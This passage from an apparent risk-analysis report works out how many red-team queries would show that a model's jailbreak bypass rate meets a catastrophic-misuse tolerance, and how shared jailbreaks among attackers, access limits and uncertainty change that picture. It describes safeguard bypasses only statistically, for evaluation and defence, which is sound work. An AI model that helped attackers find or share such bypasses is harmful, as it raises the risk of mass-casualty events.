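Dividing 5,000 expected deaths by 8.2 billion people gives an annual risk of about 6 in 10 million per person. That is below the common individual limit of 1 in a million, even though the model's risk is 50 times the regulator's tolerance.

The two results differ because an individual limit permits more total deaths when more people are exposed. For 8.2 billion people, a limit of 1 in a million permits 8,200 expected deaths a year. That would allow a 1 in 122 annual chance of an event that kills a million, which is 82 times the tolerance.

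The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally exposed. If all the deaths were in one country of 50 million people, each resident's risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 times the individual limit.

US rules for rocket launches deal with both problems by setting two limits. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the risk per launch is limited to 1 in 10,000 for the public overall and 1 in a million for the most endangered individual. An operator can't use a low individual risk to excuse a high collective one, or a low average to excuse a high risk to the people nearby.

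### Working back from the tolerance to a test

To meet the tolerance, the developer has to reduce the risk by a factor of 50. If it does so only by making bypasses rarer, it can find the rate it needs by running the calculation in reverse:

1. The tolerance allows 0.0001 events a year. Since 1% of attackers with a bypass cause an event, it allows 0.01 such attackers a year, or one per century.
2. With 50 attackers a year, each can have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a bypass.
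3. With 2,000 queries per attacker, the bypass rate can be at most 1 in 10 million attacker queries.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the bypass rate is below 1 in 10 million queries takes about 30 million independent red-team queries without a success. If red-teamers found one bypass, they would need about 47 million queries in total.

The test would have to be about 43 times as large as the largest campaign that Cunningham and colleagues report, which had 695,000 queries. At the pace of their production-grade trial, about 114 queries an hour, it would take 263,000 hours, or more than 130 people working full time for a year. Software could send queries much faster, but those queries would probably not be independent.

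A developer could also look for bypasses after launch. Campos and colleagues suggest counting jailbroken interactions per month as one indicator of how well safeguards work. But the tolerance is one successful attacker per century, so finding none would be weak evidence that the model meets it. One confirmed case in the first year would be much stronger evidence that the risk is too high, because a model that met the tolerance would have only a 1% chance of producing one.

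The developer can get part of the reduction from factors other than the bypass rate. Suppose better classifiers reduce the bypass rate to 1 in a million, account bans limit each attacker to 400 queries, and stricter checks on orders for dangerous materials halve the chance that an attacker with a bypass succeeds. These reduce the risk by factors of 5, 5 and 2, for a total factor of 50. Testing the bypass rate would then take 3 million queries, which is still a lot but more realistic.

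However, the developer would also need evidence for the other two reductions, and it doesn't control the last one. Clymer and colleagues' risk model can include such outside defences, either as a lower chance of success or as less harm per success. A developer that relies on them should say so, because its safety claim would fail if a government relaxed the checks.

### Working back to a level of access

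Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also work backwards from a limit, but they solve for how widely a developer can offer a model. For each type of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, then subtract the harm without AI. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to it.

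They multiply this by an *exposure scalar*, which is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion a year, the scalar would have to be 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%. Access restrictions would therefore have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm. In the invented example, the equivalent scalar is 2%, because the risk has to fall by a factor of 50.

The 1.5% is a target, and Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing access scheme meets it. To check whether a scheme meets it, an auditor would need to measure how often false customers pass identity checks, how often attackers get around monitoring, and how often they take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as their own illustrative estimates.

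California's act applies the $1 billion figure to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion estimate is a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. About 73% of their total comes from common crimes such as phishing, most of which cause far less than $1 billion in damage each. If every crime cost $500,000, about 136,000 of them would add up to $67.9 billion, and none would come near the act's threshold.

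To compare the estimate with the act, an analyst would need to know how often AI contributes to an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The yearly total could be very high even if such incidents almost never happened. It could also be much lower even if they were more likely, since a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $10 billion incident adds only $100 million to expected yearly losses.

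### When all 50 attackers share a bypass

The invented example assumes that attackers work alone. Suppose instead that anyone who finds a bypass shares it with the 50 attackers, who all have it from the start of their projects. This is a worst case, because a real bypass would probably appear partway through the year and might stop working before everyone had finished.

The chance that somebody finds a bypass is still 39%. If that happens, all 50 attackers have it, each with a 1% chance of causing an event, so the expected number of events is 0.5. Multiplying this by the chance of a bypass gives about 0.197 expected events for the year, or 197,000 expected deaths. Given a shared bypass, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Multiplying this by the 39% chance of a bypass gives about a 16% chance of at least one event in the year.

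The table adds an intermediate case, in which the attackers form ten groups of five and share only within their own group.

| | No sharing | Groups of five | All 50 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses found per million attacker queries | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that somebody finds a bypass | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Expected number of attackers with a bypass | 0.5 | 2.4 | 19.7 |
| Expected deaths a year | 5,000 | 24,000 | 197,000 |
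| Chance of at least one event a year | 0.5% | 2.4% | 16% |
| Chance as a multiple of the tolerance | 50 | 240 | 1,550 |

A red team measuring how often its queries uncover a bypass would get the same rate in all three cases. The cases differ in what attackers do after one of them succeeds, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as how quickly people share jailbreaks and how long the jailbreaks keep working.

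With 197,000 expected deaths, the individual risk also rises to about 24 in a million per person per year, so the model now exceeds the individual limit it seemed to meet.

If all 50 attackers share the bypasses they find, meeting the tolerance requires a bypass rate of about 1 in 400 million attacker queries. Testing for a rate that low would take about 1.2 billion queries without a successful bypass. The developer would do better to stop long before that and spend the money on finding and fixing bypasses quickly.

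### Checking a published figure

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. Outside readers can still check whether a published figure supports the conclusion drawn from it:

1. Identify the event, the denominator, the period, the baseline, the population of attackers, whether the figure is a mean or a median, and what it assumes about dependence.
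2. Convert the estimate to the tolerance's unit.
3. Split the tolerance if several models or developers share it.
4. Carry the uncertainty through to the comparison.

The table applies the first step to two published estimates.

| Item | Righetti, 14,000 deaths a year | Anterola and colleagues, $67.9 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deaths in epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people | Harm from cyber attacks of any size |
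| Denominator | Year | Year |
| Period | Undated future in which AI has passed two capability thresholds | Estimated for June 2026 |
| Baseline | Included, at about 2,000 deaths a year | Subtracted, at about $500 billion a year |
| Attackers | Individuals and very small groups | Five tiers, from low-skill criminals to states |
| Mean or median | Median of simulations | Product of single estimates |
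| Dependence | No allowance for shared methods | Types of attack treated as separate |

Even a familiar denominator such as a year can mislead readers. Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit of one event per billion flight-hours into one event per 114,155 "plane years" by dividing a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, so a plane year is a year of non-stop flying. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit is one event per 333,000 years.

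A test may underestimate the risk if it leaves out the most capable attackers. Suppose one of the 50 attackers in the example is as skilled as the outside experts who got past an earlier classifier system, and is certain to find a bypass. If attackers don't share bypasses, the expected number who have one rises from 0.5 to about 1.5, and the risk triples to 150 times the tolerance. A trial that included only people like the other 49 would not detect this increase.

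It also helps to check that the published inputs multiply to the published result. In the summary, Righetti estimates that 33% of people without a biology PhD who can make a virus would overcome the real-world obstacles, but the results section uses 26%. With AI, the annual epidemic risk is about 1.4% using 33% and about 1.1% using 26%, while the reported risk is 1.05%. The reported risk comes from simulations, so it needn't match exactly, but it is probably based on 26%. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

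#### Converting the estimate

Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year can't be compared directly with a tolerance of a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event that kills a million people. Using the lognormal distribution described earlier, the report's ranges imply an annual chance of about 1 in 190 that an epidemic kills more than a million. The baseline chance without AI is about 1 in 1,300, so AI adds roughly 1 in 220, or 45 times the tolerance.

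The baseline risk without AI is about seven times the tolerance, so no AI safeguard could bring the total risk within that limit. If the tolerance applies only to the risk that AI adds, safeguards would need to remove about 98% of that added risk to meet it.

#### Splitting the tolerance

Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a risk "budget" that a developer can divide among capabilities, for instance by allowing more risk from coding and less from biology. A regulator could divide a national or worldwide tolerance among developers in the same way.

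Suppose five developers offer equally safe models, and the 50 attackers in the example divide evenly among them. Each model then adds a 0.1% annual chance of an event. A developer that compares this risk with the whole tolerance will find the risk 10 times too high. If each developer gets a fifth of the tolerance, or 1 in 50,000, each model's risk is 50 times its share, the same ratio as for all five models together.

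The developers have to divide the attackers and the tolerance consistently. If each developer counted all 50 attackers as its own but compared its risk with only a fifth of the tolerance, it would conclude that its risk was 250 times too high. Attackers can move to the weakest model, so equal shares are only a starting point.

The wording of a tolerance should make clear whether it applies to each model or to all models combined. Campos and colleagues give the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that "an LLM" enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They define a tolerance as an aggregate level of risk, which suggests a combined limit, but a developer could read the example as a limit for its own model. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one enabled such damage would be about 65%.

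#### Carrying the uncertainty through

The worked example used single numbers as inputs, but an analyst would have ranges. Suppose the 90% ranges are 10 to 250 attackers, 0.5 to 50 bypasses per million queries, and a 0.1% to 10% chance that an attacker with a bypass causes an event. The range for bypasses is about as wide, in relative terms, as the 90% interval for a rate estimated from one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

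Multiplying the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, would give too wide a range, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they are independent and lognormal, the analyst can combine their spreads by adding the squares on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range is then about 0.00013 to 0.19 events a year, or 1.3 to 1,900 times the tolerance. The true risk has about a 96% chance of exceeding the tolerance, so the model fails despite the large uncertainty.

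The mean is about ten times the central estimate, at roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 5,000.

Anterola and colleagues base their estimate on a baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The additional harm scales with the baseline, so it could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion reference throughout that range. Whether the harm from access limited to vetted customers also exceeds it depends on the baseline, so they make their strong claim only about public access.

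A developer also has to decide how confident it wants to be that it meets the tolerance. A central estimate at the tolerance would leave about a 50% chance that the true risk was higher. With the ranges above, 95% confidence would require a central estimate about 38 times lower than the tolerance, or around 1 in 380,000 a year.
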